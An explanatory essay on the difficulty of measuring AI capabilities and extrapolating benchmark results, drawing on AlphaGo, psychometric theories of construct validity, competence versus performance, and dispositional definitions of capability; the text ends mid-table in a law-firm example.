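# Why measuring AI capabilities is hard: extrapolating success from one task to another

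## What it means to measure an AI capability

An AI capability is something an AI system can do across a range of cases, such as solving school arithmetic problems, translating business letters or finding faults in computer code. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so developers, academics and government institutes give a system a limited number of test problems, count its successes, and infer how it would do on other problems. Companies use the results to choose products, and governments use them to write safety rules. Both usually care more about the problems outside the test than the ones in it.

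### From a problem to a score

Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can do school arithmetic. The company first chooses a *task*, which is a kind of problem with a rule for what counts as success. Here the task is to solve word problems for ten-year-olds, and success means giving the correct final number. The company then collects 200 such problems. In one, a baker packs 24 rolls into bags of four, and the model must work out how many bags she fills. Each problem is an *item*. The fixed set of 200 items and the scoring rule together form a *benchmark*, which other people can run on other models to compare the results.

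A model takes a test through a *harness*, the software, prompts and tools that connect it to the test items. The harness passes each problem to the model, adds instructions, may supply a calculator, and extracts the answer from the reply. Small choices in the harness change the number of answers counted as correct. For example, if the harness treats the last number in a reply as the answer, it records "she fills six bags of 4" as 4 and marks it wrong, even though the model correctly answered six.

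Suppose a company gives a model 200 school arithmetic problems and it gets 170 right. Its *score* is 85%. This score measures *performance*, the observed result on particular items under particular conditions. The statement "the model can do school arithmetic" is about *capability*, and it also covers problems the company didn't test, such as those with larger numbers, odd wording or irrelevant details.

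Statistics closes only part of this gap. If the 200 items are a random draw from a large pool, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. With p = 0.85 and n = 200, the standard error is about 0.025, so the model's success rate on the whole pool is probably within five percentage points of 85%. This estimate applies only to that pool. If the pool contains no problems about train timetables, testing the model on a thousand more items from it would not show how well the model handles timetables. The formula also cannot show whether the items test arithmetic or, say, memory for published solutions. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

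*Training compute* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers, used to train the model. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the developers choose and the model does not learn from data, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. If a second model scores 90% on the same benchmark, it may differ from the first in compute, hyperparameters, training data and harness all at once, so we can't tell from the five-point gap which of them mattered.

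### Two versions of one inference

People infer from an AI system's success on one task that the system, or the method used to develop it, will succeed elsewhere. The company with the arithmetic model, for example, wants to know whether the same model can check its invoices. If the developers reached 85% with a new training procedure, a rival laboratory will ask whether applying that procedure to a different model would produce a similar gain in chemistry.

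The answers can differ, since a procedure might work in many fields even though each model it produces is useless outside its own. A model might also handle invoices well because of its earlier training, even if the new procedure improved only its arithmetic. Running an existing system on a new task often takes little work, whereas testing a method usually means building another system.

### AlphaGo

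DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a well-documented case of the problem of extrapolating a method's success from one task to another. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. The victory over Lee came about ten years earlier than most experts had expected, and it raised the question of what else the method could do.

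The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how the program worked. It had three neural networks, which are mathematical functions adjusted during training to fit examples. The developers trained one network on 28 million positions from 160,000 expert games to predict the expert's move, then improved it with games the program played against itself. They trained another on 30 million positions from self-play to estimate the winner from a position alone. The third was fast enough to play games out to the end. During a match, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used all three networks to simulate many continuations of the game, concentrating on those that looked promising.

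Several features of Go made this possible. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, described the class of games to which Go belongs as perfect-information, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic and discrete. In plainer terms:

- The rules are fixed and short, so programmers can write them into the system.
- Both players see the whole board, so the program never has to guess at hidden facts.
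- There are no dice, and the rules determine exactly what follows from each move. A computer can therefore simulate Go perfectly and generate as many practice games as the hardware allows.
- Each game ends with a clear winner, which gives the training procedure a verdict without a human judge.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists further features of Go that suited AlphaGo's networks in particular. The rules are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points, the board looks the same after rotation or reflection, and there are no draws. Chess and its Japanese relative, shogi, lack most of these features. In chess, for example, pawns move only forward, a queen can cross the board in one move, and games can end in a draw.

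The DeepMind team tried the method on chess and shogi anyway. Their program AlphaZero learned from self-play alone, starting from random moves, with the same network architecture and almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. Symmetry and the absence of draws had been plausible reasons for the method's success at Go, but it also worked without them. All three games had the four features listed above (draws aside), so the experiment could not show whether the method would work without those.

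AlphaZero also shows that a training method can carry over to a new task when the systems trained with it do not. Silver and colleagues used the same method for Go and chess, but they trained a separate instance of the program for each game. Marcus argued that a human Go player can say whether there are more black stones than white, try to lose on purpose, or move to a smaller board, while the DeepMind programs could do none of these without retraining. He based this on the programs' design and had not run them on such tasks.

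AlphaGo's ability had limits even within Go. In the fourth game against Lee, its search missed the importance of Lee's move 78, and it lost the game. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a proposal for documenting reinforcement learning systems, attributes the failure to how much the move differed from the situations in AlphaGo's earlier games.

### Which later problems resembled Go

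| Problem | Fixed, known rules | Everything visible | Exact simulation | Clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and shogi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with draws |
| Formal mathematical proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, software checks each step | Yes |
| StarCraft II (video game) | Yes | No | Yes, by running the game | Yes |
| Robots in the physical world | Only in part | No | No | Depends on the job |

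In formal proof, mathematicians write every step in a language that a computer can check. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments in which researchers train AI systems, places formal proof in the same broad class as board games because in both the solver has all the necessary information from the start. *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry to the 2019 AI Robotic Racing Competition* (2021) puts robotics at the other end of the range, because a robot has only a partial view of its surroundings and much of the real world is hard to model or simulate.

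If a problem lacks one of the features in the table, that is a reason to doubt that AlphaGo's method will carry over to it, but other methods may still work. StarCraft II players act in real time and cannot see everything their opponents do, yet DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster rank in 2019. A problem can also have a clear verdict and still be unlike Go. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) before a checker marks its answer right or wrong, and the mark does not show which tokens led to the result. This difficulty comes up in *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Eric Jang.

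DeepMind's own account of what followed is favourable. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written by the company's head for the tenth anniversary of the match, calls the theorem-proving system AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This fits the table. Hassabis also lists AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. He links AlphaFold to Go mainly because both involve an enormous number of possibilities to search.

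The list is good evidence that parts of the approach were useful elsewhere, but poor evidence of how often the approach works, because a developer chose the examples and all of them are successes. Marcus had complained about this in 2018, when he suspected, without offering proof, that DeepMind had tried its earlier video-game system on Go and not reported a failure. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing the number of failed attempts. Hassabis also writes that AlphaZero mastered any two-player game of perfect information, but the 2017 paper reports on only three games. The claim about the other games is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from success on some tasks to success on others.

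It is also unclear what "the method" was. *Learning to Play* finds no single new technology in AlphaGo, which combined and refined existing ones, and each of its three networks added to its strength. The hardware also varied. The version that played Lee ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips, while its stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran on four. Tuning contributed too. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that adjusting hyperparameters before the match with Lee raised the program's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 66.5%. A laboratory hoping to repeat the success on another problem has to guess which of these ingredients to copy.

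### Early work on the question

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) observed that researchers working on evaluation mostly produced individual benchmarks and rarely asked how the benchmarks were related. He wanted a model to explain those relationships and what drove progress on each benchmark. Following the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, he distinguished evaluating a task, such as one vision benchmark, from evaluating an ability, such as vision in general, and suggested a hierarchy with tasks at the bottom, abilities in the middle and general intelligence at the top.

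Brundage saw two obstacles. First, the best result on a task depends on the hardware, the available data and how much people have adjusted the system by hand, so he preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural. Other things being equal, he argued, a result represents less progress in AI the more human adjustment went into it. Second, the abilities in his hierarchy came from research on human intelligence, and he doubted that they would apply neatly to machines. He added that even if one system is good with language and another at perception, people may not be able to combine them into a single system that does a customer service job requiring both.

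Four years later the problem had reached policy discussions. On 30 October 2019 the AI Index, a project that tracks developments in the field, brought more than 150 experts to a workshop at Stanford University. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that speakers who had tried to automatically track published results found that models differed in their data sources, preparation methods and training methods, which made them difficult to compare even on the same benchmark. In the arithmetic example, scores of 85% and 90% on the same 200 items may not measure the same thing.

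Other speakers discussed how far benchmark results generalise. Christopher Potts of Stanford said that claims of "human-level performance" in language always rest on certain scores on narrow benchmarks, though the public often takes them as claims about general human abilities. He gave the example of a sentence beginning "Father Chrostmas is also known as". A person ignores the misspelling and answers "Santa Claus", while the language systems of the time had a reasonable chance of getting it wrong. Andrew Lohn of the research organisation RAND considered whether armed forces could license AI systems much as authorities license people. A licensing body would have to decide which tasks differ enough to need a separate licence, and how much a system or its surroundings may change before the system must be retested. Mishra and colleagues report that he thought the necessary tests were not yet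 mature enough.

These cases share three difficulties. Nobody knows in advance which tasks are similar for a machine, so success on one task does not show which others it can do. An improvement may come from data, compute, tuning or the team's skill rather than from the method credited with it. And the idea of an ability comes from studying humans, whose skills tend to occur together in ways that a machine's might not.

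## The idea of an ability in psychology and what changes when the subject is a machine

In psychology, an ability such as reasoning, working memory or spatial ability is a *construct*, a property that psychologists infer from test results because they can't observe it directly. One good score on a set of number puzzles doesn't establish that a person reasons well, because practice at number puzzles could produce the same score. Psychologists therefore give many people many different tests and look at which scores correlate.

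### How psychologists measure abilities

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first intelligence test in the early twentieth century, to distinguish children with mental disabilities from children with behaviour problems. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), Charles Spearman then noticed that people's results on seemingly unrelated tests were correlated, and he proposed a single factor of general intelligence to explain the correlations. Later psychologists arranged abilities in a hierarchy with the same three levels that Brundage suggested for AI. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, for example, continuing a number sequence is a narrow task and reasoning is a broad ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) reports that specialists widely regard CHC as the theory of human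 abilities with the most empirical support.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe how psychologists build a test. They start with a theory of the property, write items that should depend on it, and give the items to a sample of the people for whom they intend the test. They then estimate how strongly each item depends on the property, using a model such as

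Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on item i, ξ is the person's level of the property, αᵢ is a constant for that item, and εᵢ is noise. The item's *loading*, λᵢ, is how much the score on the item rises with the property. Psychologists replace weak items and repeat the procedure until the test works for that population, but it may not work for another. For example, the SAT, an American university admission test, suits older teenagers but not young children.

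Psychologists have studied constructs such as cognitive ability in humans for over a century. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites long-term studies in which measures of cognitive ability predicted academic grades. A psychologist who has measured a person's broad ability can therefore predict, to some extent, how that person will do on tasks they have not yet attempted.

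Hernández-Orallo wanted AI evaluation to move in the same direction, from *task-oriented* tests, which cover jobs specified in advance, to *ability-oriented* tests, which measure properties that should help with many jobs, including new ones. Brundage used his distinction between tasks and abilities in 2015. In a 2017 survey that Chollet cites, Hernández-Orallo linked the two approaches to different definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky defined the field by tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, while John McCarthy, in Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase, stressed tasks for which nobody had prepared the machine. Hernández-Orallo thought ability-oriented evaluation was still at a very early stage.

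The better approach depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues accept that a driving test is the right test for a system that only has to drive, but they recommend measuring spatial reasoning if people want to know whether a system can navigate a new building, recognise a rotated shape and draw an engine. They also write that if a system does very well on communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, people can confidently predict its performance as a general medical assistant without testing it on specific medical tasks. But the studies they cite to show that such constructs predict performance followed people, so the prediction is safe only if the same constructs support medical work in a machine.

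### What does not carry over from people

Psychologists can assume that the people they test have broadly similar learning histories. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the general abilities used in learning it will also help with other tasks. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things involved when people play chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of them. Chollet writes that its developers had learned how to build a chess program, and that neither the program nor their knowledge generalised beyond similar board games.

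Chollet concludes more generally that developers can "buy" skill at a task without producing a system that can do much else. They can build their own knowledge into the system, as Deep Blue's developers did, or supply enormous amounts of training data. He describes a program that stores situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but the added data would not make it any better at handling situations unlike those it has stored.

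A table listing the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would score 100% on any test of two-digit addition, but it would be useless for adding three-digit numbers. A child who scored 100% would probably be able to add three-digit numbers too, after a little instruction.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could play only a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found within days how to beat it reliably.

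Chollet's argument shows that high skill does not prove generality, but it does not show that a system trained on a great deal of data must lack generality, since training can also produce a general procedure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes experiments in which small neural networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) developed a general algorithm for it alongside memorised answers. Chollet also argued that the deep-learning systems of 2019 generalised only to cases close to their training data, but his main argument does not depend on this claim. He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if people only want the system to do that task. For other purposes, he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience, and he designed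 the ARC puzzles to do this.

Designers of intelligence tests also assume that people have not practised the items. This was hard to guarantee for machines even before language models. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet thinks that in such cases the programmer has solved the puzzles and the computer merely runs the solution. A language model's training text may also contain the test items and their answers. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, compare this to a man who seems to be an expert on Ming vases but has memorised which vases in the test are forgeries. Outsiders cannot check for this in many commercial models because the companies keep the training data private.

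A psychologist usually knows who took the test and expects that person to be much the same next week. What a language model's score describes is less clear. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, note that one benchmark score often mixes the effects of the underlying model, the developer's hidden instructions, safety filters and external tools. The answers may also be unstable. Wang and colleagues report that reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially alter a language model's responses. People would hardly notice this change.

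Certain human skills also tend to occur together. People who think quickly tend to have high cognitive ability, so psychologists use processing speed as one indicator of intelligence. Smaller language models usually run faster than larger ones, but, as Wang and colleagues note, this does not make them more intelligent. Freiesleben cites studies that suggest some models do extremely well on reasoning tests and very badly on tests of working memory, two abilities that should go together according to CHC theory. Machine skills may be correlated in their own ways, and a general factor may even appear in their scores, but evaluators have to establish this from data on machines.

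### Competence and performance

Language models can also do worse on a test than their underlying ability would allow. Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish this underlying ability, which they call *competence*, from performance on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. A student may pass without competence by cheating, or fail because of nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids attributing knowledge to a machine.

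According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence (what they can do) from performance (what they do on a test). Evaluators who follow this advice have to allow for things that can lower either side's score. People get tired and misread questions, while language models may fail because of the prompt format or a limit on answer length. If only one side has an extra handicap, the difference in scores may reflect that handicap.

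Millière and Rathkopf describe a flawed comparison between people and language models. Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a distant subject, and the people did better. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

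The form of the question can matter just as much. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether language models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied" by asking them which sentence was better English and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to each. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model can be sensitive to grammar but unable to meet the extra demand of judging a sentence in words. Computing time has a similar effect. Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the same model may fail a problem when these steps are limited to a short length but solve it when they can be longer.

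One weakness of the distinction is that anyone can use it to excuse a failure. For example, researchers disagree about puzzles in which a model must work out how one string of letters turns into another and apply the same change to a new string. Language models did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models did poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Both explanations fit the drop in scores. Lampinen's result is more convincing than such a reply alone, because he removed the suspected obstacle and the models succeeded.

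People often measure other creatures against an inflated picture of human competence, a habit the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" (discussed in *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). An evaluator may dismiss a person's grammatical slip as carelessness but treat the same slip by a language model as proof that it has not learned the rule. The remedy is to count the errors of both humans and models under matched conditions, or to discount both for a stated reason.

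### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Even under good test conditions, it can be unclear what a test measures. Suppose a laboratory builds a benchmark of number sequences, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and calls it a test of reasoning. Freiesleben contrasts three accounts, all from research on human testing, of what would make that name correct.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. According to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, good reasoners should do well on both logical syllogisms and number sequences, and they should tend to have good working memory. Freiesleben adds that emotional intelligence should be largely unrelated to reasoning. The sequence benchmark is a valid measure of reasoning to the extent that its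 scores show this pattern.

In 1989, Samuel Messick examined the step from a test score to its interpretation and use, and Michael Kane later refined his account. A high score on number sequences may be good evidence that a model can solve more sequences but poor evidence that it can fill in tax forms. Each use requires its own argument, which includes the background assumptions and the consequences of relying on the score.

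Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the most demanding. It holds that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists as a property of the person or machine taking it, and differences in that property cause the differences in scores. If a language model has no such property, no benchmark can measure reasoning in it.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. He also complains that Messick and Kane offer little help in saying what reasoning is. Cronbach and Meehl's account gives benchmark designers definite steps. They write down the expected relations first, build a benchmark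 for each task, combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, and check whether the scores of many models show those relations. Testing one model on many tasks is also much easier than getting one group of people to take dozens of tests.

Borsboom replies that even large correlations are not enough. Shoe size correlates with reading skill among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure reading skill. Scores on two AI benchmarks could rise together because newer models had seen more of the answers to both, and that correlation would not help predict success on new problems. Freiesleben answers that if a real cause exists, the expected correlations must appear, so checking them is at least necessary. He is right, but bad tests can also pass that check.

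The reply from Kane's side is that people use scores to make decisions, and a company cannot tell from a well-supported network whether it can trust a model with its invoices. Freiesleben largely accepts this, and expects Messick and Kane's approach to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. Kane accepts that theoretical constructs such as reasoning usually need a network to support them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether evaluators should start with the meaning of a construct or with the intended use of the score.

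A harder problem for Freiesleben is which network to use. He recommends starting with CHC, even though it is a theory of human beings, so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning readers expect. Suppose models then score high on reasoning and low on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the network does not hold for machines, and researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. If researchers revise the network instead, they also change what "reasoning" means, and readers can no longer draw the usual conclusions from being told that a model reasons well.

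### Whether to give machines human tests

Developers have often given language models exams written for people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compares the model's results with those of human test takers on university admission tests and the LSAT, a test for law school applicants. Other researchers have given models intelligence tests and personality questionnaires.

Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to stop treating such results as measurements of human traits. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

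One example is the claim that language models have human-like personalities because their average scores on a questionnaire resemble those of people. A model might answer 4, on a scale from 1 to 5, to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring rule reverses the answer to "I am quiet", so that 4 becomes a 2 and the average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a program that printed 4 every time would score like an ordinary person.

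Sühr and colleagues propose *measurement invariance* as a condition for comparing groups. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of test scores X, ξ is the property, y is a particular level of it, and g is the group. Among test-takers with the same level of the property, scores should have the same distribution whichever group they belong to. Suppose that children tend to fail arithmetic problems with long stories while language models tend to fail those with long numbers. A child and a model could both score 85%, but the test would not be measuring the same thing in both. Researchers can look for such differences by estimating the loadings λᵢ separately for people and for models.

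Sühr and colleagues cite failures mainly from questionnaires on personality, sexism, racism and morality, so their case against ability tests rests more on their general argument. They are also arguing against one interpretation of the results. A model that passes a law examination has still answered those questions correctly, whatever trait the examination measures in people.

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about psychology, but they also warn against giving human tests to machines unchanged. They want to keep the methods of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Evaluators would identify the constructs that explain an AI system's behaviour, write test items for them, and check that the results are consistent and predict something useful. They could adapt a human construct where it helps. For example, they could remove awareness of one's own emotions from emotional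 intelligence and keep the ability to recognise and respond to other people's. Sühr and colleagues also call for measurement theory and allow that some machine traits may overlap with human ones. The two groups differ mainly in how much they would keep of human constructs and tests, and both would require new evidence from machines before anyone relied on the scores.

Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", of assuming that a machine lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. If a language model has a general algorithm for addition, it can add, even if no human adds that way. A method that fails on new cases, such as a table of memorised sums, does count against competence. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, because those are the ones we know, but they would treat them as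 a guide for the search rather than a requirement.

### Definitions made for machines

Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea in philosophy, that a person has an ability if they would succeed on trying. Applying this to AI systems, they say a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They call producing such directed output "trying" for convenience and do not claim that models have intentions.

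Evaluators can define "trying" for a language model by how its answers respond to two kinds of change in the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If evaluators change 23 to 24, the answer should change. If they ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead, the answer should stay the same. A model that passes both checks counts as trying to add, even if its answers are wrong. Now suppose the prompt also contains an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model still gives the correct answer for 23 + 34, but it doesn't count as trying to add, because it is following the instruction and would also output 57 for 24 + 34.

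In a full evaluation, evaluators make such changes for many problems, discard the outputs that fail the checks, and calculate the success rate on the rest. They repeat this under several sets of background conditions. Suppose the arithmetic model that answered 170 of 200 problems correctly passes the checks on 180 problems, including the 170 it got right. Its success rate is then 94% (170 of 180) instead of 85%. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence becomes weak if few outputs remain.

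The rule may also be too generous to models. A model that adds correctly when a problem is worded one way and wrongly when it is worded another way fails the check on wording, so evaluators discard its output on the grounds that it was not trying, although a user would call this behaviour unreliable. Harding and Sharadin do not regard the check as final. For some abilities, such as translation, almost any change to the text changes the problem, so evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

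The definition also requires separating the model from its background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes a list of tokens and assigns a score to every possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the software that divides text into tokens, the rule for choosing the next token, and any filters. In Kevin's case, the conditions are the light in the room and the time he has with each vase. Harding and Sharadin admit that this division is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation may count as part of the model.

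A model may be able to check invoices with some prompt that the company will never find. For decisions about use, Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend holding constant the conditions that the user cannot change and choosing test problems like those the system will be given.

Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as a *disposition*, a stable property that concerns what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if struck hard enough. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) also treat abilities as dispositions to succeed, as part of a proposal for comparing systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images.

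Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. For a capability, π consists of *demands*, the features that make a task harder. To measure the capability, evaluators keep the system the same, vary the demands, and record how the probability of success changes. They must choose and measure the demands before they test the system. Otherwise "difficult" would only mean "often failed". Voudouris and colleagues raise this objection to many uses of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures.

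They illustrate this with arithmetic. The behaviour v is a correct final answer, and π covers three demands: the number of steps, the number of digits, and the complexity of the carrying. Adding 47 and 38 requires carrying, while adding 42 and 35 does not, so evaluators can vary the carrying and keep the other two demands constant. The table applies the idea to two of the demands, with invented results for two models on the same 200 problems.

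| Problems (50 of each kind) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps, short numbers | 50 correct (100%) | 50 correct (100%) |
| Few steps, long numbers | 48 correct (96%) | 40 correct (80%) |
| Many steps, short numbers | 40 correct (80%) | 48 correct (96%) |
| Many steps, long numbers | 32 correct (64%) | 32 correct (64%) |
| All 200 problems | 170 correct (85%) | 170 correct (85%) |

Both models score 85%, but a company whose invoices have many lines and small amounts should prefer Model B. If the problems covered more levels of each demand, evaluators could draw a curve and report, for example, the largest number of steps at which a model still succeeds nine times in ten. Unlike the overall score, that number would not change if someone added easy problems to the benchmark.

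Voudouris and colleagues hope that such curves will support predictions beyond the tested range, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without destroying it. This works only if the evaluators have chosen the right demands and the curve keeps its shape beyond that range. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes mathematical problems hard for language models. A model that has trouble reading numbers in columns may fail on invoices that have few steps, short numbers and no carrying, and a curve based on those three demands would not predict the failure.

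## When a result on one task supports a claim about another

An evaluator who draws conclusions about untested problems from results on tested ones always assumes something about how the two are related. The assumption is easiest to defend when the evaluator chose the tested problems at random from a pool that also contains the untested ones.

### What random sampling supports

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test set. Suppose the set has 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool. The standard error, calculated as for the arithmetic test, is about 0.049. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 50% to 70%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate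 for the pool about 95 times in 100. With 400 questions, the interval would be half as wide.

As with the arithmetic test, the result applies only to problems in the pool. The system could solve 20% or 90% of the problems that people defending real networks face, and either rate would be consistent with the interval.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together justify using a model's test score to predict its performance on further items of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the model, so developers must not have trained it on them. Each item must be drawn independently from the same source, and there must be enough items. The paper calls this inference *generalization* and distinguishes it from *extrapolation*, which goes from one benchmark to others, and from *conceptualization*, which goes from benchmarks to a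 whole kind of task, such as classifying images.

Even collecting new test items the same way as the originals can be hard. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to measure progress. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by copying the original procedure, and existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on them. Sampling error cannot explain the drop, because the original test set had roughly 100 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how they had collected the photographs caused it. The models kept their order, so their ranking carried over to the new photographs better than their scores did.

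### Rival descriptions of the same answers

A larger sample does not help with a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in 1955. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. It seems reasonable to predict that the next one will be green too. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before some future time t, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit the prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

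Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, finds a similar problem in benchmarks. Suppose a model correctly answers a set of legal questions that each come with the text needed to answer them. The model could be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a supplied text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources, and the results fit all three descriptions equally well. But the descriptions lead to different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks for a memo and it has to find the current law itself. Testing it on a thousand more questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the three descriptions.

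Goodman's own answer was to prefer words that people have long used to make successful predictions, such as "green", over words they haven't, such as "grue". This helps less with benchmarks. People have long used "legal reasoning" to make successful predictions about other people, but a machine may have learned to answer legal questions in a way that makes that history irrelevant.

A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or it may do well whenever questions are short, self-contained and similar to its training data. Benchmark names are a poor guide to what the tests measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on capability benchmarks with different labels often correlate as strongly as scores on benchmarks that share one. Evaluators need cases where the two explanations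 imply different results. For example, they could ask the same legal questions with and without the supplied text, or test the model on the lawyers' actual requests.

### Why two supported steps may not form a chain

A company that wants to use a model usually has to combine several results. The developer reports a high benchmark score, the company infers that a product built on the model will write good drafts, and it expects its staff to correct the remaining errors. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step may not be good evidence for the conclusion. He writes this *non-composition principle* as

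Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and Warr(C) means that the evidence for C is strong enough for its intended use. The combined inference C₂ ∘ C₁ makes C₁ first and then C₂. The crossed arrow means "does not imply".

Two steps in an argument connect only if the second starts from what the first established. Reynolds checks this by comparing five features: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The table uses his example of a benchmark and a law firm that both deal with "legal tasks".

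| Feature | Benchmark | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with a search index, prompts and review by a lawyer |
| Population | New items written to fixed templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's records |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tools and scoring | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Serious defects left in the final memo |
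| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

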